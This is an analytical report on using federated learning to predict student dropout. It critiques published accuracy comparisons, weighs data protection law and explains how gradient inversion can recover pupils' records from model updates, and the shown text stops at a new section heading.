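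A department could also train separate models for groups of similar schools, such as rural and urban ones. *Single-Round Clustered Federated Learning via Data Collaboration Analysis for Non-IID Data* (2026) favours grouping when clients (here, schools) differ severely. Changes to a single shared model often stop helping then, while a separate model for each client may have too little data. The department would first have to find out which schools are similar without seeing their records.

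### Who should the clients be?

Some federated projects train a model across a few organisations with many records each, which engineers call the cross-silo setting. Others train across many personal devices, each with one user's data, which they call the cross-device setting. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026), for example, trains a model on users' devices to detect when students in online courses lose concentration.

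Federated learning systems also differ in how the data are divided. In horizontal federated learning, clients have the same fields on different people, as when every school records attendance and marks for its pupils. In vertical federated learning, clients have different fields on the same people. A school might hold a child's absence records, while the social services department records whether the family receives benefits.

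Basic FedAvg works only for horizontal data. In the vertical case, neither body can train the full model alone, because each lacks some of the inputs and perhaps the outcome. They must first work out which records belong to the same child. The European Union guide describes private set intersection, which finds the entries that two datasets have in common without exchanging the datasets. The two bodies must then exchange intermediate results during training, which is more complicated than averaging finished updates.

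The best choice depends on who already has the records:

- **A municipality** that stores all its schools' files on one system gains little by treating the schools as separate clients. It can train centrally for its own purposes and take part in a state project as a single client. If each school keeps its own files, the schools are the natural clients, and the data are horizontal. Combining school and social services records would need the vertical kind.
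- **A university group** fits the cross-silo, horizontal setting well. There are few members, each has thousands of students, and most have technical staff. They do have to agree on what each field means.
- **A tutoring app** can use pupils' devices as clients if it marks and stores answers on the device. If the company's server marks the answers, the company already has the records, and Tertulino and Almeida conclude that training on each student's device is then pointless. They suggest institutions as clients instead, which makes sense if each school stores its own pupils' answers.

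Treating each student as a separate client in federated learning makes little sense for predicting dropout. Most students in the dropout data used in *Federated Learning Analytics* (van Haastrecht, Brinkhuis and Spruit, 2024) have fewer than five course outcomes to learn from. Question-answering data are more suitable because one student may answer thousands of questions, though some answer only one.

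Very small clients also limit what a model can learn. Tertulino and Almeida gave each student a set of personal parameters, but FedAvg hardly changed them in 1,000 rounds. This was because only one client trained each student's set, and averaging over the 115 students in each round diluted the change. A different averaging rule did train the parameters, but predictions on later work did not improve.

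### A separate model for each school

The simplest way to avoid sharing records is local training, in which each school trains a model on its own records and sends nothing to anyone. This avoids client drift and requires no agreement with anyone else, and the model can reflect the school's particular pupils.

A local model's weakness is the small number of cases it has to train on. Van Haastrecht and colleagues found that local models remained competitive with up to 20 clients, but each client had about 500 students or more. A large university should probably start with a local model before joining anything more complicated. Each of the fifty schools would struggle with one, because it is smaller and has only 16 leavers to train on.

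### A finished model from elsewhere

A school with too few records can use a model that another institution has already trained. Gardner, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, with real records from four US public universities. The universities shared only finished models, which predicted whether first-year students would enrol again the following autumn. Each university trained on records from before autumn 2019 and tested on that term's students.

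They compared a locally trained model with three ways of using other universities' models. In direct transfer, a university uses one other university's model. In voting transfer, it runs the other three universities' models and averages their predicted probabilities, so it needs no training data of its own. In stacked transfer, it adds the predictions of all four models, including its own, to its students' records and trains a new model on the combined data.

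The table shows how AUC changed from the local model. Its last two columns give the gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four groups of students, defined by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority.

| University | Training records | Students who returned | AUC change, direct | AUC change, voting | Group gap, local | Group gap, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
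| A | 20,000 | 80% | −0.057 to −0.015 | −0.022 | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| B | 1,000 | 57% | −0.041 to +0.004 | +0.025 | 0.311 | 0.255 |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | −0.094 to −0.043 | −0.050 | 0.121 | 0.083 |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | −0.039 to +0.019 | +0.003 | 0.321 | 0.364 |

Direct transfer was risky because three of the twelve combinations were clearly worse than the local model, and a university without past data could not have known which model to avoid. Voting reduces that risk, and none of its four results differed significantly from the local model. Stacking brought no detectable benefit.

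Gardner and colleagues conclude that voting performs about as well as local training. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. At universities B and D, the margin of error is about 0.12 AUC in either direction, so the test could have missed a substantial loss. At C, the estimated loss of 0.05 falls just short of statistical significance and may well be real.

Transferred models were not consistently less fair than local ones, but the local models already had large gaps between groups. At universities B and D, the AUC for the best-served group was more than 0.3 higher than for the worst-served. A university that imports a model therefore has to check it on each group, as it should with its own. It also has to check combinations of characteristics, because looking at sex and minority status separately hid much of the difference.

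These results are better than those of the course models that gave nearly random predictions at another university. This may be partly because AUC ignores the threshold for flagging a student, and the threshold caused some of the trouble there. The four universities also spent a year agreeing on common definitions and converting their records. In an earlier study by Jayaprakash and colleagues, which Gardner and colleagues cite, an early-alert model found 85 per cent of at-risk students at the college that built it and between 61 and 84 per cent at four partner institutions, which is still useful to a college with no model.

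Voting would help a new school among the fifty that has no past records, but it would probably work less well than at the universities, because each of the other 49 schools would have trained its model on very few leavers. Averaging the models' predictions makes them more stable but cannot recover patterns too faint for any single school to detect. A large district with similar pupils would be a better source of predictions.

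### What each arrangement asks of a school

| Arrangement | The school's computers | The school's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | Export the records | Convert records to a common format and send them securely |
| Local training | Train and run a model on an ordinary computer | Build, test and update the model |
| Finished model from elsewhere | Run the model | Convert records to the model's format and check its predictions |
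| Federated, schools as clients | Train whenever the server starts a round, with access to the records and the internet | Convert records to a common format, maintain and secure the software, deal with failures |
| Federated, pupils' devices as clients | Little, but pupils' devices must be charged and online | Help pupils with the app, whose developer does most of the work |

Computing power rarely limits the training of a dropout model. A network the size of Tertulino's, with about 5,600 parameters, takes up some 22 kilobytes, and an ordinary office computer can train it on 400 records in seconds. Over 1,000 rounds, each school would send and receive only about 45 megabytes in total. Schools can therefore run many more rounds than phones can, and could use short training steps to limit client drift. Few schools, however, have the hardware to train a large language model.

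Staff time is harder to find. Federated learning needs the same common format as a central pool, so it doesn't save the year that the four universities needed for preparation. Gardner and colleagues did not try it because they judged that the work of settling what FERPA allows, and then arranging the sharing, might be too much for many institutions. Instead, they exchanged finished models only once.

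Errors are also harder to find when nobody can see all the records. If one school counts absences in half-days and the others count in days, an analyst with the pooled file would soon notice that the school's numbers are twice as high. In federated training, the school's update skews the shared model. The European Union guide suggests that the server ask clients for summary statistics, or check whether including a client's update makes the shared model better or worse. The second check can also catch a client that deliberately sends false updates, but it may wrongly exclude a school whose pupils really are different.

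Fifty schools without technical staff would struggle to each run the training software reliably. If the municipalities that oversee the schools already hold their files, the municipalities could act as the clients instead. There would be fewer machines to maintain, and each update would draw on more records, though it could still reveal something about individual pupils.

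## How much accuracy is lost when records stay at school?

In the best-controlled experiment on student data, federated training lowered AUC by about 0.01 compared with central training. The clients in that experiment were individual students, and there is still no comparable evidence for whole schools. Other papers report gaps of up to four percentage points, but these often have causes other than where the records were kept, such as a different kind of model or a much larger training set.

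The gap between central and federated training shows how much accuracy the fifty schools lose by not pooling their records. To see what a school gains by taking part, federated training must also be compared with local training, where each school trains alone. A study without that local baseline can show that the loss is small, but not that federated learning is worth the trouble, because a school that trains alone also keeps its records on site.

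### A gap of 2.73 points in Brazil

Tertulino started from 2,087,904 records of Brazilian ninth-graders in Saeb, the national assessment, and predicted which pupils scored above the median in mathematics. The central model was right 63.96 per cent of the time and the federated model reached 61.23 per cent. Tertulino calls the difference of 2.73 percentage points the "cost of privacy" and considers it marginal. However, the two models differed in several ways:

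| | Central model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Type | XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees | Neural network |
| Training records | About 1.67 million | Those of 50 randomly chosen schools |
| Accuracy quoted | Final result | Best of 20 rounds |

Any of these could produce a gap. XGBoost often does better than a neural network on data in rows and columns, wherever the data are stored. The federated model also had far less training data. If the 50 schools averaged 200 pupils each, it learned from 10,000 records, less than 1 per cent of what XGBoost had. In the published code, only ten of the schools train in each round. To isolate the effect of federation, Tertulino would have had to train the same neural network on the pooled records of the same 50 schools.

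The 61.23 per cent comes from round 15, and by round 20 accuracy had fallen to 60.32 per cent. Tertulino found the best round by checking each one against the test data, which a department can't do before it uses a model. With the final figure, the gap between the central and federated models is 3.64 points. Guessing gives 50 per cent on this task, so the central model beats guessing by about 14 points and the federated model by about 10. The federated model therefore loses about a quarter of the central model's advantage over guessing, which is hard to call marginal.

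The comparison may also understate how accurate the federated model could be. Its final AUC was 0.68, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 63 per cent at the best cutoff if its scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves for both groups of pupils. Part of the gap could therefore come from a badly chosen cutoff. Tertulino gives no AUC for the central model, so readers cannot check this.

The experiment would also be hard to repeat exactly. The method section describes 10 rounds with 5 passes over each school's data, but the results cover 20 rounds and the code sets 10 passes.

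The study also has no local baseline, so its results do not show whether the 50 schools gained anything by training together. The results do not support Tertulino's argument that the alternative to training together is often no model, because Inep publishes these records and Tertulino trained the central model on them.

### The same network on both sides

Tertulino and Almeida made a similar mistake in the first version of their study of tutoring data, where they compared a central XGBoost model with a federated neural network. They withdrew those figures in the November 2026 revision. There they trained the same network both centrally and with federated learning, tuned the settings separately for each, and repeated every run with ten different random starts.

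| Model | Central AUC | Federated AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, tuned | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| Same network without learned profiles | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Logistic regression | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| Neural network with the first version's settings | 0.775 | 0.630 |

The first row shows a drop of 0.011. Tertulino and Almeida put the plausible range at 0.004 to 0.019 after allowing for chance in which students were in the test data. The true drop may be towards the lower end, because the central network had about 100 tuning attempts and each federated method had fewer than 40. Central XGBoost reached 0.789, so the type of model made almost no difference on this dataset, though it could still have mattered for the Saeb scores.

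The second and third rows suggest that the loss comes from the profiles, short lists of numbers that the full network learns for each student and each skill. These profiles raise AUC by about 0.01 in central training but don't raise overall AUC in federated training, partly because federated training hardly trains the student profiles. A model that uses only simple inputs, such as past success rates, avoids this source of loss. That is encouraging for dropout prediction, where logistic regression on attendance and marks is common.

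The loss of accuracy also depends on the decision being made. For choosing a student's next skill, the relevant measure is AUC within each student, which was 0.736 for the central network and 0.734 for the federated one. The two networks ranked the same skill first for 89 per cent of students. A teacher deciding which students in a class need help has to compare them with each other, so the full loss of 0.011 applies.

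The last row shows why tuning matters. With settings that worked well for centralized training, the federated network lost 0.145 in AUC, about 13 times as much as the tuned one. It did worse than predicting from each student's past success rate, which gives an AUC of 0.689. A developer who saw only the untuned result would wrongly conclude that federated learning does not work for this task. Ending training too early could mislead them too, because the tuned network had reached an AUC of only 0.668 after 100 of its 1,000 rounds.

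The tuned federated network also needed a different cutoff. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it predicted success in 77 per cent of cases, but students succeeded in only 64 per cent. A platform that used this cutoff would move students on too early.

This study is careful, but it covers only one American mathematics platform in 2009–2010 and students with at least 50 answers. It includes no models trained on a single student's data, which would make little sense when the median student has nine training examples. If the clients were schools instead of students, each would have far more examples, and they would differ from one another in other ways.

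### When does a shared model beat a school's own?

Van Haastrecht and colleagues compared central, federated and local training on three tasks. They predicted course results for 32,593 students at the UK's Open University, whether students on a self-study platform would answer the next question correctly (using the EdNet dataset), and who would drop out of online courses (using data from the KDD Cup 2015, a data-mining competition). For each task, they divided the students among up to 100 clients.

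Federated training stayed close to central training throughout. Local training kept up until there were about 20 clients, and then fell behind:

| Task | Students per client, with 100 clients | Gain of federated over local |
|---|---|---|
| Course results | About 300 | 4.32 points of accuracy |
| Next answer | About 100 | 0.10 AUC |
| Dropout | About 2,000 | 0.05 AUC |

The fifty schools, with 400 pupils each, are closest in size to the Open University clients. They might gain more than those clients did, because they have fewer cases to learn from. Only 5 per cent of their pupils leave, whereas 31 per cent of the Open University students in the pass-or-fail task failed.

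But van Haastrecht and colleagues assigned students to clients at random, so every client had a similar mix of students. Real schools differ from one another, which causes client drift in federated averaging but also gives local models their main advantage, that they can fit the particular pupils of one school. A random split removes both the drift and the advantage. Both changes favour federated learning, so 20 clients is a poor guide to when real schools should train a model together.

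The models also differed. Local clients used XGBoost with its default settings, federated clients used a neural network, and the best central models were XGBoost or CatBoost, a similar tree method. Default XGBoost can easily overfit the records of 100 students, so a simpler local model might have done better, which would have reduced the apparent benefit of federation.

High accuracy also meant little in one of the Open University tasks, which was to separate students who passed with distinction from those who just passed. Since 80 per cent just passed, always predicting a plain pass would be right 80 per cent of the time. The best central model reached 81.0 per cent, so a federated model could lose only about one percentage point before it did no better than that constant prediction.

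Singh and Karthikeyan (2025) also tested all three arrangements in *A Federated Learning Neural Network For Student Dropout Prediction*. They used 3,630 records from one Portuguese polytechnic and simulated 50 clients. They report an accuracy of 96.28 per cent for central training, 92.80 for federated and 91.75 for local. Federated training, which leaves the records in place, was therefore about 3.5 points less accurate than central training and only about one point more accurate than local training.

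The 3.5-point figure is hard to trust because Singh and Karthikeyan added artificial dropout records to balance the two classes before they set aside the test data. The test set therefore probably included artificial students who closely resembled real ones in the training data. It has 858 records, although a fifth of 3,630 is only 726.

The central model's results are also inconsistent. Of the students it flagged, 90.8 per cent were true cases, and it found 90.4 per cent of all true cases. On a balanced test set, those two figures imply an accuracy of about 91 per cent, not the reported 96. The same calculation gives about 92 per cent for both the federated and local models. The three arrangements may therefore have performed almost equally well.

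Hospitals are a useful comparison because researchers have tested local, federated and pooled training at real institutions. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), federated averaging across three institutions had an AUC 0.011 to 0.024 lower than training on their pooled records. A slightly better version of the averaging did no better than the institutions' own models, with differences of +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008. FedAdam, a third method of combining the updates, had an AUC 0.132 to 0.168 lower than the pooled model. Large institutions may therefore gain nothing from federation, even when it appears to lose little accuracy compared with pooling, and a poor choice of method can lose far more accuracy than federation itself.

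That is relevant to universities, which can have tens of thousands of students. It applies less to the fifty schools, because each has too few leavers to train a good model alone and has many partners to learn from.

### A score for privacy that counts clients

Van Haastrecht and colleagues wanted to help policymakers weigh privacy against performance, so they proposed a single score called FLAME (federated learning analytics metric):

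$$\text{FLAME} = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{K}}{1 + (p_c - p_f)}$$

$K$ is the number of clients, $p_c$ is the performance of the central model and $p_f$ that of the federated one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The top of the fraction stands for the gain in privacy and the bottom for the loss in performance. With 50 clients and an AUC loss of 0.0315, the score is

$$\frac{1 - 0.02}{1 + 0.0315} = \frac{0.98}{1.0315} \approx 0.95$$

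Twenty clients with no loss at all also score 0.95. On this measure, a department should be equally happy with either arrangement.

The score is seriously flawed because the number of clients is a poor measure of how well anyone's data are protected. If a school divides its pupils into two groups and registers each as a client, $K$ rises and the score improves, though the same school still holds the same files. Smaller clients may expose pupils more, since an update based on ten children reflects each child more strongly than one based on 400. The formula also gives local and federated training the same privacy gain when the number of clients is the same, even though a school that trains locally sends out nothing and a federated client sends out new parameters in every round.

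FLAME also gives performance too little weight. In the task of predicting the next answer, the central model had an AUC of 0.757. If 100 clients produced a model that only guessed, with an AUC of 0.5, it would score 0.99 divided by 1.257, or 0.79. A federated model from four universities that exactly matched the central one would score 0.75, so a policymaker who followed FLAME would choose the model that guesses.

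It would be more informative to report performance and privacy separately. This would mean giving the central, federated and local results for performance, then describing who receives which data or parameters and how much an attacker can learn from them.

### When most students drop out

*Federated Learning for Data Analytics in Education* (Fachola, Tornaría and colleagues, 2023) used the same KDD Cup competition data, from XuetangX, a Chinese platform for online courses. Its central neural network was right 81.7 per cent of the time. Van Haastrecht and colleagues point out that 79.3 per cent of the students dropped out, so predicting dropout for everybody would be almost as accurate.

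Fachola and colleagues themselves give a dropout rate of 76 per cent. The network beats the majority-class baseline by either 2.4 or 5.7 points, depending on which count is right. In both cases, a federated model can come within a few points of the central one after learning very little. Average federated accuracy was above 76 per cent in every setting, but it clearly beat both baselines only when more than one school took part in each round, where it was at least 80 per cent.

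The data do contain useful information about who drops out, though accuracy doesn't show it well. Van Haastrecht and colleagues reached a central AUC of 0.881 on this dataset.

Fachola and colleagues then compared local, federated and central training for simulated schools of 1,000 students each. They first drew the students at random, so that the schools were alike. Central training did best, local models came second with an average accuracy of about 81 per cent, and the federated model came last. The federated model may have needed more rounds. It had 10, but in another experiment with the same two passes per round it took an average of 16 to match the central model.

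In a second version, the schools differed sharply. Fachola and colleagues sorted students by the share of their courses that they had dropped, and filled each school from one category. The best arrangement then depended on the kind of school:

- **Low dropout.** These nine schools did best with their own models. The central and federated models did worse for them than for any other group.
- **Medium dropout.** Local models had their worst results here, and both shared models did better.
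- **High dropout.** All three arrangements worked about equally well.

This is one of the few education experiments that report which schools do worse with a shared model. There were so few low-dropout schools that the average across schools would have hidden their poor results.

But the schools are artificial in a way that favours local training. At a school where only one student in ten drops out, a model that always predicts "stays" is 90 per cent accurate. A local model can learn this from the school's dropout rate alone. A shared model, trained mostly on students who drop out, may predict too many dropouts at that school. Giving each school its own constant in a shared logistic regression could correct much of this error. So the result shows that schools need a model adjusted to their dropout rate, but it may not show that they need to train alone.

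### Real courses and classrooms

Newer studies more often use real divisions, though these are usually courses within one university. In *Ranking-Based At-Risk Student Prediction Using Federated Learning and Differential Features*, Yoneda, Švábenský and colleagues used 12 courses at Kyushu University in Japan as clients, with 1,136 students in total. They trained the same neural network ten times centrally and ten times federatedly on logs of students' digital textbook use. They then ranked the students of five other course groups by their risk of a low grade.

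The next table uses PR-AUC, a measure that is high when the students ranked as most at risk actually are at risk. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of students who are at risk.

| Test course | At-risk students | Random ranking | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme (a programming language) | 24 of 52 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Security | 18 of 93 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
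| Information and communication | 42 of 96 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Signal processing | 17 of 93 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Programming | 26 of 57 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Federated training lost no accuracy in any of the five courses. How the researchers prepared the data mattered more. They used the differences in activity between pairs of students in the same course, rather than each student's activity directly, so it did not matter that some courses use the textbook much more than others. Without this step, the federated scores were 0.01 to 0.10 lower. The fifty schools could try something similar, for example by comparing a pupil's absences with those of others at the same school.

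The test was still fairly easy because all the courses belonged to one university and used one textbook system, and the training data included other years of the same five courses. Yoneda and colleagues did not test a local model, such as one trained only on earlier years of the same course, which would have been the obvious alternative for a lecturer.

Tertulino and Almeida (2025), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for At-Risk Student Prediction*, divided 22,437 Open University students by their seven course modules and treated each module as an institution. Central logistic regression had an AUC of 0.86, a federated neural network 0.84, and federated logistic regression with artificially balanced data 0.85. The paper describes a central neural network but doesn't report its results, so no two reported models differ only in whether training was federated. The closest comparison is between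 the two logistic regressions, but their 0.01 difference combines the effects of federation and balancing.

Some researchers find that federated models beat central ones. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Link Predictions Among Peers in Online Classrooms Using Federated Learning* (2025) tests predictions of which students in an online class will connect. Ordinary federated averaging did slightly worse than central training, but a personalised method, which adapts the model to each classroom, did better in every classroom. The central method produced a single model for all classrooms, though a developer with all the records in one place could adapt that model to each classroom too. The experiment is good evidence for adapting models, but it doesn't show that keeping the records apart improves them.

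*Federated and Cross-Domain Student Performance Prediction* (Sam, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for final grades in Portuguese and mathematics. The best central model explained 83 per cent of the variation in grades. The shared federated model was only moderately accurate, but adapting it to each client's data improved it considerably. Several models trained on the Portuguese grades and applied unchanged to mathematics did worse than predicting the average grade for every student. If two subjects can differ this much, a department should expect some schools to need a model adapted to their own data.

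### Training on wrong outcomes

Accuracy can also suffer if someone tampers with the training data. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker reverses some of the recorded outcomes, for instance by marking pupils who left as having stayed. Khalil and colleagues found that federated models withstood this attack better than models trained without federation, and that the two were about equally accurate when nobody tampered with the data.

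It is unclear how far this carries over to the fifty schools. If one school of average size reverses all its outcomes, 2 per cent of the pooled records are wrong, and in federated averaging that school's update has a weight of 2 per cent, so neither arrangement has an obvious advantage at that point. Central training has an advantage later, because an analyst who can see the records may notice that a school reports a dropout rate of 95 per cent. Honest mistakes, such as coding "left" and "stayed" the wrong way round, have the same effect as attacks and are probably more common.

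### The test that fifty schools would need

The table shows the main results from education. For each result, the last column gives the main reason why the difference between central and federated training may not measure the accuracy lost by leaving records at school.

| Study | Clients | Central | Federated | Local | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertulino | 50 schools | 63.96% | 60.32% (best round 61.23%) | Not tested | Different models, far more central data |
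| Van Haastrecht and colleagues | Up to 100 random groups | AUC 0.757 (answers), 0.881 (dropout) | Close to central | Competitive up to about 20 clients | No real differences between clients |
| Fachola and colleagues | Simulated schools | 81.7% | About 80% | About 81% | Constant prediction gives 76–79% |
| Singh and Karthikeyan | 50 parts of one polytechnic | 96.28% | 92.80% | 91.75% | Inconsistent central figures |
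| Tertulino and Almeida, course results | 7 course modules | AUC 0.86 | AUC 0.84–0.85 | Not tested | Models not matched |
| Yoneda and colleagues | 12 courses | PR-AUC 0.43–0.83 | PR-AUC 0.46–0.83 | Not tested | One university |
| Tertulino and Almeida, tutoring | 1,159 students | AUC 0.788 | AUC 0.777 | Not tested | Clients are not schools |

The two studies with the best-matched models found a loss of 0.01 or none, so a small loss is plausible for schools too, at least with a simple model and proper tuning. There is much less evidence on whether federated learning beats local training at real schools, and on which pupils gain or lose. None of the studies in the table compares central and federated results by sex or ethnic group.

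A fair test for the fifty schools would meet these conditions:

- **Real schools.** Each client holds the records of one actual school, including the small and unusual ones.
- **The same pupils.** Every arrangement trains on the same earlier cohorts and predicts the same later one.
- **The same kind of model.** Central, federated and local training each get logistic regression, for example, with equal effort spent on tuning. If the federated model adapts to each school, the central one does too.
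- **Simple alternatives.** The test includes a constant prediction, a plain rule based on absences, and the average of finished models from other schools.
- **A fixed stopping rule.** The researchers choose the number of rounds without looking at the test data, and repeat the training several times.
- **Results for each kind of school and pupil.** They report AUC, and also how many future leavers each model finds when the department has a fixed number of tutoring places.

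Even this test would need more than one year of data. If a fifth of the 20,000 pupils are in the test set, it contains 200 leavers. At an AUC of around 0.75, the margin of error for one model is about ±0.04. Comparing the models on the same pupils makes the margin for the difference smaller, but the test could still miss a gap of 0.01. For a single school with four leavers in its test data, the margin is about ±0.28, which makes the result almost meaningless. The researchers would have to combine several years of data or group similar schools.

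They would also need permission to put all the records in one place to train the central model for comparison. In Brazil, approved researchers could simulate the fifty schools in Inep's secure rooms and compare all the arrangements before any school installs new software.

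## Does training at each school satisfy the law?

Training at each school makes some legal duties easier to meet, mainly those on minimisation, retention and security. The schools still need a legal basis, a compatible purpose and a notice to families, because training a model on pupils' records is processing wherever it happens. How much further federated learning helps depends on whether the updates and the finished model are personal data.

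### What becomes easier

The state department receives no pupils' files, so it has no second copy to protect, correct and eventually delete. Lieftink, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, interviewed 14 European specialists and held a panel discussion with five. They found that federated learning helps with data minimisation and storage limitation but makes it harder to check data at the source. Security improves in one respect, because a thief who breaks into the server finds no attendance files. But the schools have fifty systems to secure, and an attacker can pick the weakest.

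Training at each school doesn't improve data minimisation there, because it uses the same columns as before. It can even lead schools to collect more data. In *Finterai*, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined a start-up that wanted banks to train a shared model for detecting money laundering. If every bank had to supply the same columns, some would have to collect customer data they did not otherwise need. The authority advised a design that lets banks wait to collect data until they know they will use it. The fifty schools have the same problem if the model uses parents' education and only thirty of them record it. The department should choose columns that all the schools already have.

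Rules on sensitive data also apply inside the school, so using the race column needs the same legal grounds as in a central pool. The European Union guide on federated learning suggests that keeping such data in place helps a controller show in its impact assessment that the project is proportionate. This does not remove the need for those legal grounds.

As for transfers abroad, the records stay in the country, so a foreign server causes difficulty only if the updates are personal data.

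### Legal basis and purpose

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined these questions in 2022 with two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. The providers wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY concluded that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, because it interpreted the purposes in Swedish health law as technology-neutral.

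IMY was stricter about combining the results. It considered that the providers would be disclosing patient data to each other, because either could, with some effort, attack the model to obtain personal data from the other. That disclosure needed its own legal basis, and Swedish patient data are generally secret. IMY did not determine whether any exception to secrecy applied, and it said that other forms of federated learning might lead to a different conclusion.

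How much participants can learn about each other's updates depends on how many take part. When two hospitals average their parameters, each can subtract its own contribution and work out exactly what the other sent. With fifty schools, each can work out only the combined contribution of the other 49. The department's server, however, receives every school's update separately unless the schools add further protection.

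For each of the fifty schools, helping its own pupils stay in school is probably a compatible purpose, as it is when the records are pooled centrally. But each school is also helping to build a model for the other 49, and it needs legal authority for that too. That authority can come from a public programme with a proper basis in law, but not from a supplier's wish to improve its product, even if no record leaves the school. Federated learning would therefore probably not have solved the Danish municipalities' problem.

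### Who is the controller?

The department becomes a controller by deciding on the model and its purpose, even if it never sees a record. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cite the Court of Justice's *Wirtschaftsakademie* ruling on this point. In that case, an education company that ran a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for visitors' data, though the company had no access to the data.

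Each school, or the municipality that runs it, remains a controller too, so the department and the schools are probably joint controllers of the training. Article 26 of the GDPR requires them to agree on who does what, and pupils can exercise their rights against any of them. The LGPD doesn't require such an agreement, but its Article 42 makes controllers jointly liable if they are directly involved in processing that causes damage.

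The software company's role resembles that of Finterai, the Norwegian start-up. Datatilsynet considered the banks to be the controllers because they had decisive influence over why and how to use the data. It considered Finterai probably a processor. A company that also helps to set the purpose and choose the data may become a joint controller, according to the law firm Fylgia's (2026) account of IMY's view on AI that a customer and a supplier develop together.

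As with coded records, a processor cannot call the updates anonymous just because it cannot identify any pupils itself. Under the EDPB guidelines, the test is whether the controller can identify them.

Medical researchers have dealt with this by contract. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes one consortium whose members signed a joint controller agreement. In a European pilot study, the partners signed agreements like those used for multi-hospital clinical trials, because their exchange of gradients legally counted as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation. The fifty schools would be wise to sign a similar agreement, since it would do little harm if the updates later turned out to be anonymous.

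### Reading a pupil's record from an update

An update can reveal a whole record. Suppose a school trains the logistic regression model on a single pupil, who has 3 absences and receives free meals (recorded as 1). The error $e$ is the predicted probability $p$ minus the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a pupil who left and 0 for one who stayed. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss changes when that parameter changes. With the usual loss function for logistic regression, the gradients are

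$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = e\,x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = e$$

If the error is −0.3, the gradient is −0.9 for absences, −0.3 for free meals and −0.3 for the constant $b$, known as the bias. The server divides the first two by the third and gets 3 and 1, the pupil's record. The negative error also reveals that the pupil left ($y = 1$), because if $y$ were 0, the error would equal the predicted probability, which cannot be below 0.

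Sending changed parameters instead of gradients does not prevent this. The server can subtract the parameters it sent out, which leaves the gradients multiplied by a step size, and the step size cancels out in the division. Taking more training steps doesn't help either when there is only one record, because every step is a multiple of that record.

Adding a second pupil makes a big difference. Suppose this pupil has 10 absences, no free meals and an error of 0.2:

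| | Error | Error × absences | Error × free meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pupil | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Second pupil | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The server receives only the sums (or their averages, which give the same ratios). Dividing by −0.1 now gives −11 absences and 3 for free meals, values that match no pupil. With 400 pupils and ten columns, the update has 11 numbers, while the file has 4,000 values and 400 outcomes. Several training steps per round make the pupils' data even harder to recover, because the errors change after each step and the server receives only the total change.

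But the server receives another 11 numbers in every round. If the school takes one step per round, the server has 4,400 numbers after 400 rounds, as many as there are unknown values in the file. Many of these numbers will be nearly redundant, so having them does not mean that anyone could solve for the records, but the small size of one update is still not proof of anonymity. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats federated updates as repeated releases of a model's parameters.

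### What attacks have achieved

Neural networks can leak more than logistic regression because they produce many such sums at once. In a common design, each unit in the first layer is active for only some records, and its gradients add up only those records. If a unit was active for just one pupil, the server can recover that pupil's record by division, as in the single-pupil example.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to attack data in tables, which many people had thought safer than images. A wrongly reconstructed row of numbers can look plausible, unlike a wrongly reconstructed face. The attack therefore includes an algebraic check that a region of the data contains exactly one record, which tells the attacker which results are correct. It recovered exact records and outcomes from large batches (a batch is the group of records that contribute to one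 training step).

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports even stronger attacks on images and tables. An attacker who only watched a single round of honest training recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128. Earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters.

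These results are for training with one step per round. If a school goes through its records several times before sending an update, the records are harder to reconstruct from that update. The fifty schools therefore face a trade-off, because training briefly in each round limits client drift but makes their updates more vulnerable to these attacks.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) is more reassuring. It covers attacks that start from a random guess and adjust it until it would produce the observed update. Against modern image systems, and with a server that follows the rules, reconstructing even a single image appeared improbable. This is consistent with the two newer studies, whose attacks solve for the records directly. A small network that predicts student dropout, in which every column feeds into every unit of the first layer, is also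 more like the networks that direct attacks exploit than a large image system is.

No one seems to have published an attack on the updates of a federated model that predicts student dropout. Ebrahimi, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *The Transition from Centralized Machine Learning to Federated Learning for Mental Health*, found little federated work on students' mental health and listed privacy protection among the topics for future research. Schools therefore have to use experiments on other data to judge the risk.

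In their European Union guide, the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's AEPD consider reconstructing training data complicated and expect it to recover only a fraction of the data. But they warn against assuming that the updates or the resulting models are anonymous, and want a technical and legal analysis when a project begins. AEPD's *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025), which announced the guide on 10 June, repeats the warning.

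So Tertulino's description of the parameters as anonymous is not true in general. An update may well be anonymous if a school with 400 pupils trains a simple model in several passes over its data. It is much harder to defend calling an update from one pupil's device anonymous, because the server usually knows whose device sent it and every number in it comes from that pupil's answers.

### Was this pupil in the training data?

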